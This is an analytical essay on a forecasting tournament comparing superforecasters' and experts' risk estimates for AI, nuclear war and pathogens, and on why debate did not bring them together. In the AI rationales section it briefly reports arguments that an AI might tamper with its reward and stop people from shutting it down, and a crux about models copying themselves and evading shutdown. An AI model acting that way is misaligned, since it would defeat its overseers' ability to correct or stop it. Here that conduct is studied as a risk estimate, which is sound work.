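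The gap narrowed much further when FRI changed both the assumption and the date. It asked about extinction by 2200 if "transformative AI" had arrived by 2070. FRI defined that arrival as a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. Superforecasters put the risk at 3% and experts at 5%. Some of this agreement may arise because the survey, unlike the tournament, did not define extinction. Still, superforecasters thought AI extinction much more likely when they could assume powerful AI and had an extra century to consider.

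### The exception for natural pathogens

Catastrophe from natural pathogens is the only row in the first table where superforecasters were more worried than experts, with a median of 1% against 0.85%. Such a small difference means little with only seven experts. It matters more that these experts, unlike those on the other risks, did not give higher estimates than the superforecasters.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that both groups used clear past data sensibly and reached similar answers where it existed, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, bioengineered pandemics and dangerous AI. His example of a tournament question with clear past data is whether a natural pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The historical record suggests a chance of roughly 20%. Both groups went lower because medicine has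 improved, with superforecasters estimating 3.63% and experts 8.14%.

However, those two answers differ by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the gap on nuclear catastrophe. On extinction from natural pathogens, the gap widens to 5.6. Past data may have limited the disagreement, but the groups were no closer on ordinary pandemics than on an unprecedented nuclear war. The ratios fit another pattern at least as well, in which the groups disagree more when a disaster would kill a larger share of humanity.

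### Pathogens, laboratory leaks and bioweapons

Biorisk experts were much more worried than superforecasters about engineered pathogens overall. In the main tournament, the experts gave a 10.25% chance, and superforecasters a 4% chance, that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The two groups' estimates were much closer on the ways this might happen.

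| Forecast for the period to 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaks that kill at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Bioweapon attacks that kill at least 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
| Attacks by states that kill at least 100,000 people | 0.15 | 0 |
| Attacks by non-state actors that kill at least 100,000 people | 0.038 | 0 |
| Countries thought to have bioweapons programmes | 7 | 10.5 |

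The first four rows show expected numbers of events, so a forecast of 0.5 could mean an even chance of one leak. Experts expected more small attacks and more weapons programmes, while superforecasters expected more leaks and more large attacks. The superforecasters' median forecast was that 30% of a panel of specialists would think the United States had a bioweapons programme at some time between 2022 and 2050, compared with 8.5% for experts. Experts also predicted fewer official international health emergencies than superforecasters did.

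This is hard to reconcile with the experts' totals. The median expert expected no attacks killing 100,000 people before 2050, and an attack that killed 1% of humanity would count as one.

Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their forecasts of the total with their forecasts of its parts, or that the experts may have had in mind a route the questions didn't cover, such as an AI system deliberately releasing a pathogen.

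Some of the mismatch may also come from how FRI asked the questions. The forecasts in the table stop at 2050 and the totals run to 2100, so experts who expected the technology to become dangerous late in the century could give zero for one and 10% for the other without contradicting themselves. A median can also be zero when many experts expect attacks, as when four of seven expect no large attacks and the other three expect five each. Most of the biological questions were optional, so different experts may have answered the questions in different rows.

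The experts were more alarmed than the superforecasters about engineered pathogens, but not because they expected more laboratory accidents, or more attacks on the scale of 100,000 deaths, in the next three decades. This doesn't settle why the totals differ so much.

### Disagreement within each group

People within each group disagreed with one another far more than the two groups' medians differed. In the individual forecasts that FRI released, superforecasters' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 span about eleven orders of magnitude, excluding six people who answered exactly zero. The medians of the two groups are less than one order of magnitude apart.

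Much of that range matters little in practice, since one in a billion and one in 100 billion both amount to "no". The range among AI experts was narrower but harder to ignore, with all but two of the 29 giving answers spread between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. They disagreed even more for 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, reports answers from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

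Participants disagreed more about AI than about nuclear war. After zeros were removed, and then the highest and lowest 5% of the remaining answers, forecasts of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%. The equivalent range for nuclear war was about 1 in 140,000 to 4%.

Chance in who took part is unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups' medians for extinction from all causes, even though members of each group disagreed widely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the 95% confidence intervals around those medians were quite narrow. The upper limit was about twice the lower one for superforecasters and three times for domain experts, while the medians differ by a factor of six. A median can be this stable when individual answers vary wildly, because extreme answers barely move it. The narrow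 intervals do not mean that anyone was confident about the risk, and they do not account for bias in who volunteered.

Some AI experts gave forecasts much closer to the typical superforecaster's than to 3%. Hadshar reports the forecasts of the 20% of each group who best predicted what other participants would say. The five AI experts in the top 20% had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, below the 0.38% median for all superforecasters. The 16 superforecasters in the top 20% had a median of 0.088%. Five people are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the earlier doubts about what this skill measures also apply.

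The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants' forecasts were "highly correlated across topics", so people who gave higher numbers for AI gave higher numbers, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological risks. There would be little reason for this if forecasts depended only on detailed knowledge of each danger, since knowing how neural networks are trained doesn't help anyone estimate how long soot stays in the atmosphere. The correlation suggests that participants brought some general outlook to all the questions, perhaps about how fragile civilisation is or how low the probability of an unprecedented event should be. The gaps between the two groups on AI, nuclear war and pathogens are therefore not three independent signs that experts know something superforecasters have missed, or that superforecasters are right to discount what experts fear.

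## What reasons did each group give for its numbers?

FRI's staff picked out the arguments that seemed most common or influential in the team wikis. Their summaries sort these arguments by whether they support higher or lower forecasts, but don't record which group made them. Experts usually gave the higher forecasts, so the arguments for high numbers are probably closer to their views, but both groups had members on each side. Some participants wrote much more than others, and the summaries leave out reasons that nobody wrote down.

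### Would advanced AI arrive in time?

One team gave a low forecast because it thought a catastrophe would probably require AGI, which might not arrive this century. Developers had been improving AI mainly by scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power), and sceptics expected this to stop working before it produced AGI. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that they argued earlier AI methods had also improved quickly until they reached their limits, and that nobody can tell from rapid progress when it will slow. One team compared AGI to driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work.

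Forecasters on the other side replied that scaling was still working. The language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and DeepMind's Gato, a single model, could perform many unrelated tasks. One participant thought that after so many surprises, people would have to be very sure of their own theory of intelligence to insist that AGI was still far off.

Both sides cited past predictions about AI. Those with lower estimates of the risk pointed out that AI enthusiasts had repeatedly expected too much too soon for about 75 years. Those with higher estimates pointed out that AI systems had reached several milestones earlier than forecasters expected in the few years before the tournament.

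The groups' timelines for "advanced AI" overlapped a good deal. Superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. Advanced AI was defined in the question as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play.

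In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. The wording of the question mattered a lot. Superforecasters had also given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, which is a higher probability for a deadline twenty years sooner.

### How much of the gap do timelines explain?

Together with the same survey's forecasts of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, the 13% and 20% figures allow a rough calculation. Each group's overall forecast should be a weighted average of two cases:

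P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if AGI by 2070) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction if no AGI by 2070)

FRI did not ask for the last of these probabilities, but the other figures imply it. For superforecasters, 0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11%.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| AI extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
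| AI extinction by 2100 with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Implied: AI extinction by 2100 if no AGI by 2070 | 0.11% | 1% |

If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' timelines and kept their other views, their forecast would have been 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.11%, or about 0.29%. The experts' forecast would then have been about seven times theirs instead of nine times. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is the same distance, that closes about a tenth of the gap. Giving the experts the superforecasters' timelines lowers their forecast from 2% to 1.65%, which also closes about a tenth. Even if AGI before 2070 were the only way for AI to cause extinction, timelines would account for a factor of 20/13, or about 1.5, which is roughly a fifth of the gap.

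Differences in timelines could explain a much larger share of the disagreement under the survey's other definition, "transformative AI". Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of an economic boom on that scale by 2070, and experts gave 15%, almost four times as high. But these answers are hard to trust, because superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of the same boom by 2100 and experts gave 5%, and an event can't be less likely by a later deadline.

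The calculation for AGI is also rough because it combines separate medians. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so some participants may have answered after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Still, most of the disagreement seems to have been about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* examined that question with a new group of 22 people.

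### Motive and means

Participants with low forecasts saw no reason why an AI system would have ill intent. If it needed resources, it could find far more in space than on Earth. If it did get involved in human affairs, it might prefer to control people, who could be useful to it.

The main reply was that an AI system could endanger people without malice. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good results. According to one team's summary, which Hadshar quotes, the team's AI expert argued that a capable system would often find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or switch it off, so it could protect its reward only by stopping them. Other participants worried that a system might use up resources that people need to live, or that rival AI systems might fight over those resources.

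Optimists expected safety research to prevent this. They argued that the field was growing, that AI could help with the work, and that forecasters tend to underestimate defensive measures when they have no base rate. Pessimists answered that safety research was falling behind. One team cited a forecasting competition in which participants had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety, though the team acknowledged that a single benchmark is weak evidence.

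The two sides also disagreed about how an AI system could kill so many people. Those with low forecasts thought no government would give AI control of nuclear weapons, since nuclear war moves slowly enough for people to make the decisions. Others replied that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack. Sceptics pointed out that even if an AI system designed a deadly pathogen, making it would take many laboratory experiments and probably human help. They also expected the world's armies to attack any AI system that tried to take over mines and factories.

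As a last resort, the pessimists argued that an AI system able to improve itself might invent weapons nobody had yet imagined, and would need to succeed only once. That argument is hard to assess because no one can describe the inventions it relies on. But the optimists were also speculating when they predicted that companies and governments would keep AI away from anything dangerous for 78 years.

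### Could anything kill all but 5,000 people?

One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction from AI was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. The extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors is one person in 1.6 million in a world of eight billion. Participants noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about 10,000, twice the threshold. An AI system would gain little by hunting down people in remote villages, because they could not switch it off. One team expected AGI to ignore them, much as it would ignore raccoons.

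This argument is strongest for attacks in which the attacker has to find the victims. It is much weaker if AI makes the whole planet uninhabitable, because the Sahara would then offer no protection. Participants suggested that a system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or turn the Earth's matter into computing hardware.

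Disagreement about remote survivors cannot explain most of the gap on AI, because the groups already disagreed widely about catastrophe, which remote survivors would not prevent. The argument also has little bearing on existential catastrophe in the broader sense, since a few thousand scattered survivors might never rebuild civilisation.

### Which premises about AI have events overtaken?

Superforecasters have largely abandoned the long timelines of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it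 in 2047. The median expert also gave 80%, with a date of 2050.

Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, compared with the 13% chance by 2070 that superforecasters gave in 2022. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the panel includes different people and the definition of AGI has changed. AGI now means a system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The 2022 definition did not exclude physical work, so it may have been harder to meet. Even so, it would be wrong to cite the 2022 timelines as superforecasters' current view.

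Some participants in 2022 expected progress to slow, and one team thought that existing AI research was a dead end for AGI. Progress continued, and by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate, on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR. Only weeks earlier, the best result had been an hour and a half. Anyone who still expects deep learning to fall short of AGI has to explain why it would fail at a point well beyond the abilities that sceptics doubted in 2022.

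The optimists' prediction that governments would regulate AI has fared better. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The experts and superforecasters on the report's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. This evidence suggests that governments are willing to intervene, but not that their interventions will make AI safe.

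No event has yet tested the arguments about what AGI would do to humanity. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even in the slow scenario, AI becomes a capable assistant to human workers. Panel members still disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Timelines explained only a modest part of the 2022 gap in the AGI figures, so two groups with nearly the same timelines could still give very different estimates of extinction risk.

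### Nuclear war

To estimate nuclear risk, participants first had to choose a base rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that the most common choice was zero, because no nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two in 77 years, depending on whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as one use or two. Some excluded both bombings because they happened during a world war. One team noted that these choices could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

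A base rate of zero does not mean that the risk is zero. Some forecasters used the rule of three, which states that if an event has not happened in *n* years, its annual probability is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With a higher annual risk than that, the event would very probably have happened already. For 77 years the limit is 3.9% a year, but an annual risk that high would make a catastrophe almost certain over the next 78 years:

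1 − (1 − 3/77)⁷⁸ ≈ 0.95

The rule therefore excludes very little, and the groups' forecasts of 4% and 8% must have depended mostly on other evidence.

That evidence included near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis and various false alarms. Some forecasters listed them and estimated how likely each had been to end in war. If there were ten, a 1% chance of nuclear war in each would give an expected total of 0.1 wars, while a 10% chance would give one. Nobody can observe which figure is right, and governments may still be keeping some incidents secret. Participants also argued about whether the war in Ukraine had made the 2020s unusually dangerous or whether people were giving too much weight to recent news.

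Many participants thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take a large number of nuclear weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter. Some ruled out terrorism because terrorists could not plausibly obtain hundreds of weapons. Extinction would require much more. Fires would have to put enough soot into the atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world, and the cold would have to last until even well-placed survivors ran out of food.

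Estimates of the risk of nuclear winter depend on climate models that no one has tested against a real nuclear war. Their results vary with the number of explosions, the targets and the season, and soot from volcanic eruptions may be a poor guide to soot from burning cities. Some participants believed that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Sceptics added that many of the researchers behind the models had campaigned for arms control. One team pointed out that alarming results might have led the researchers to campaign, so their activism is a weak reason to dismiss the models.

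The debate over nuclear war also involved remote populations. A war between great powers would probably strike mostly the Northern Hemisphere, leaving people alive in the south, on the Arctic tundra and on Pacific islands. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a survey of the research, warns that damage to farming would spread to the other hemisphere and that trade would break down. Living far from the war would therefore give little protection against famine. But to cause extinction, the famine would have to kill even isolated communities that grow or catch their own food.

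Despite these obstacles, neither group's median for nuclear extinction came close to zero. Someone who gives a nuclear catastrophe a 4% chance, and humanity a 98% chance of surviving it, must put extinction at 0.08%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median of 0.074%. To go much lower, a forecaster would need to be nearly certain how the climate and food system would respond to such a catastrophe, which has never been tested.

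Nuclear war could also cause extinction indirectly. According to one reply to the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, nuclear war itself is unlikely to kill everyone, but it could lead to the release of biological weapons while weakening defences against them. Some participants ignored such possibilities. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that 10 of 161 forecasters gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, compared with 7 of 163 for AI. Neither the historical record nor the climate models can justify a zero probability of nuclear extinction.

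### Pathogens

FRI kept catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the discussions, so the written arguments concern smaller disasters, such as a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Williams reports that teams put the historical rate of such events at between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and most often at 0.3% to 0.35%. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such event in 78 years is 1 − 0.997⁷⁸, or about 21%. The lowest rate gives 8% and the highest 32%. The estimated rate depends on uncertain historical death tolls and on how many centuries a forecaster includes.

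Most participants then gave lower numbers, mainly because of antibiotics, vaccines, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas. Because travel now connects most of the world, it argued, a comparable disaster would need a new human pathogen. Others pointed out that travel also spreads new diseases faster, that ageing populations are more vulnerable, and that changes in climate and land use may bring people into contact with more animal viruses.

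The superforecasters' final forecast for natural pathogens was 3.63% by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. The biorisk experts' was 8.14%, or about 0.11% a year. If both groups started from the usual historical rate of 0.3% a year, the superforecasters thought that modern conditions had cut the risk by a factor of about six, and the experts by a factor of about three.

Teams had less history to use for engineered pathogens. Most counted only confirmed attacks that met a question's death threshold, which usually gave a base rate of zero. The rate was above zero for state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War. Some participants also wanted to count attempted attacks, suspected laboratory leaks and near misses.

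Participants broadly agreed that technology would make pathogens easier to alter or build, and several thought attackers would benefit more than defenders. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a virus both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would then succeed in using it.

Many participants doubted that anyone would want to use a biological weapon. A contagious weapon is difficult to aim and may infect the attacker's own side, while bombs and bullets are cheaper and more reliable. This is a good reason to expect few biological attacks by ordinary armies. The argument is weaker for a state that lacks nuclear weapons and wants a deterrent, and it doesn't apply to a group that wants to kill everyone. A few participants imagined weapons that targeted particular genes, or attackers who had first immunised their own population.

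In the rationales on AI, one team argued that a single uncontacted tribe, if it stayed fully isolated, could save humanity from extinction by the worst possible bioweapon. This may help explain why superforecasters' medians implied a much smaller chance of extinction, given a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, than the experts' did.

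## Why did discussion not bring the groups together?

Participants in the XPT gave forecasts before and after discussion, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could compare each group's first and last medians to see whether the gap between the groups had narrowed. Neither group moved far towards the other. FRI reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. On extinction from engineered pathogens, which nobody debated, the groups ended further apart than they began.

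Medians are an imperfect measure of persuasion, because they can change when nobody changes their mind. If five experts forecast 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 3% to 2%. If FRI keeps the last forecasts of people who leave, those forecasts can no longer move toward anyone else's. FRI probably did something like this in the XPT, since the published medians for AI extinction cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, more than stayed to the end.

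### Was the format to blame?

A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. That would leave about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts, so superforecasters would have outnumbered experts by almost two to one in the later stages, when the groups were supposed to persuade each other. One participant thought dropout had contributed to the lack of convergence but that other causes were more important, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

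Those who stayed had to divide their attention among 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought this spread the debate too thinly and would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but McCluskey felt that discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and McCluskey had not come prepared to explain why it wasn't. McCluskey's main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. That person could imagine a solution after McCluskey pointed out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject.

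A participant from the other side of the AI debate made a similar complaint, that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critics. Both participants agreed that the tournament gave people little chance to work through a particular disagreement in depth.

Written discussion was also slow. One participant spent about 90 minutes on an early forecast about pandemics. Comments usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant no longer remembered the details well. Another participant had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember ever doing so in a comment thread, and wanted to set up calls.

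Effort also varied widely. In comments on Alexander's essay, one participant recalled that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. Another remembered a forecaster who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Others described better experiences, especially in the later stages. These are recollections from a few people who chose to comment, and they don't show how far forecasts would have moved under better conditions.

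The way participants were paid may also have kept the groups apart. They earned nothing for their own forecasts about 2100, so they had no financial reason to revise them after hearing a good argument.

### A second attempt, with fewer people and more time

FRI tested some of these explanations in April and May 2023 through an eight-week adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which had 22 participants.

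Eleven participants were "sceptics" who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine of these were superforecasters and two domain experts. The other eleven were "concerned", mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. FRI expected them to give forecasts above 10%, and recruited many of them on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups' forecasts was much larger than in the XPT.

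Everyone worked on one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Participants also argued in a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and look for questions whose answers might change their minds. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. It paid people by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

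| Forecast of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or by about a fifth. The ratio of the concerned group's median to the sceptics' fell from 250 to 167, a reduction of only about 7% on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of the means barely changed, from about 53 to 52, because the sceptics' mean fell along with the concerned group's.

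Half of the participants did move towards the other side. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts and none raised them, while five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered them. (Another forecast rose only because the sceptic corrected a typing error.) But the arguments made during the project do not seem to explain most of the concerned group's movement. Three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously in response to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released shortly before the project began. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

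Scholars who join adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom give up their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those projects produced new studies for the two sides to interpret, while the participants in FRI's project mainly had each other's arguments to consider.

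### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations about the years to 2030, different expectations about the more distant future, and different worldviews.

To test the first, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain the concerned group's arguments that AI was progressing quickly, that nobody knew how to make it safe, and that competition would make developers careless.

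Sceptics were much more likely than the concerned group to name precaution as one of that group's best arguments. This is the argument that people should prepare for an extreme danger even if it is improbable. It supports acting on a small probability but gives no reason to raise the estimate. Some sceptics may have found the other side's policy advice easier to accept than its forecasts.

Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

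Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems the better description. The project removed several of the XPT's faults, and the sceptics had spent 80 hours on one subject. But the concerned group spent less than half as much time, and only the sceptics had assigned reading. The project was therefore a better test of whether learning more would change the sceptics' minds than of whether it would change the concerned group's. People can also summarise an argument accurately without thinking hard about whether it is right.

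Karger, FRI's research director, doubts that more time would have helped, and told Rodriguez and Harris there was no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 to 100. That is true, but nobody has tried discussions that long.

### How to value a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, events would eventually resolve the disagreement. The researchers asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would considerably change someone's forecast of the main risk. They collected about 250 ideas and turned the best into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes. They also asked for longer forecasts, taking about an hour, on four questions.

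A good crux needs an answer that would change someone's mind and a reasonable chance of producing that answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it does not, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two later forecasts, weighted by their chances, must equal the present one:

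0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

If the average came to 15%, the person would already expect to become less worried and should lower their forecast now.

To put a value on the question, the researchers calculate how much uncertainty its answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a forecast *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀ (1 − *p*)

This is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. For forecasts of 25%, 6.2% and 29.7%, it is 0.244, 0.101 and 0.264. The question's value is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer is known:

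0.244 − (0.20 × 0.101 + 0.80 × 0.264) ≈ 0.013

An oracle that revealed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe would remove all 0.244, so the crux provides about 5% as much information as the oracle. At least half of the concerned participants had a question this informative. For the sceptics, the equivalent figure was nearly 10%.

The percentage for sceptics is higher, but they had much less uncertainty to remove. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Sceptics must therefore think that almost any event that would greatly alarm them is unlikely.

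The two groups also found different questions most informative. Each group's best crux with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their forecast at all. The sceptics' best crux was whether the median XPT superforecaster would raise their forecast of AI extinction to at least 5%.

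Some popular subjects made poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast on learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the government required testing of AI systems before release. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% whatever the answer to a question about AI's ability to write code, so by their own account, rapid progress in programming would not have brought the sceptics closer to the other side.

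### Why the best crux closes only about 5% of the gap

The researchers also measured how much each question would reduce disagreement between two people. They paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. For 49 of them, the best question with a 2030 deadline was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down.

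The researchers ranked all 121 pairs by how much this question would reduce each pair's disagreement. The forecasts below are from the median pair, "Blake" and "Yael" (both aliases).

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
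| Forecast if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael would disagree more if METR found the abilities and less if it did not. To calculate the expected gap, the researchers needed one probability for METR's finding, so they took the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which corresponds to 22.2%. This gives

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

The gap shrinks by about one point, or a little under 5%. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points and 5.35%. They seem to have taken the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement and applied it to the original gap.)

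Even this small reduction depends on whose probability for METR's finding is right. The expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, if Yael's 31.5% is right, and 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right. Yael cannot expect to become less worried on average, for the same reason that the two possible forecasts in the earlier example had to average 25%. The expected gap is smaller under Blake's probability only because Blake thinks METR's finding is less likely than Yael does.

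A crux could close nearly all of the gap between two people's forecasts if they agreed on how an event would affect the risk but disagreed about whether it would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think the risk would be 90% if AI set off an economic boom by 2030, and below 1% otherwise. Alice gives the boom a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether the boom has happened, their estimates of the risk will be almost the same.

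The real participants also disagreed about the boom. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Their median forecasts of existential catastrophe if this happened were 26% and 0.5%, still a ratio of about 50. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make one less likely, since people would probably have to control AI well to get so much economic value from it. The other four did not expect it to change the risk.

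The 5% figure is for a single question, and several answers together might close more of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations, and they couldn't add up the individual effects because the events are related. For instance, an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is also more likely to be able to write and release new AI software.

The figure is also an average over the possible outcomes. If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. That would bring the groups much closer in ratio terms, but the median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that METR would find the abilities. If it did not, the concerned group's forecast would fall to about 23%.

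Most of the cruxes have deadlines in 2030. METR's question could be answered yes before its deadline of 31 December 2030, but nobody can know that the answer is no until then. The concerned group has therefore not yet had the evidence that would account for most of the expected convergence.

Nobody knows whether people will change their forecasts as they said they would. Participants forecast how their estimates would change if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second deadlier than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%, below where they had started. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because governments were paying more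 attention to AI.

### Looking for better questions

FRI might have failed to find the best cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each to forecast the risk of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and then which events would change that forecast considerably. Each event needed at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event had happened. Together, the questions formed a branching diagram, or conditional tree.

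The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions and asked eight forecasters to rate them. Seven were official superforecasters and the eighth had a comparable record. They also rated the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms.

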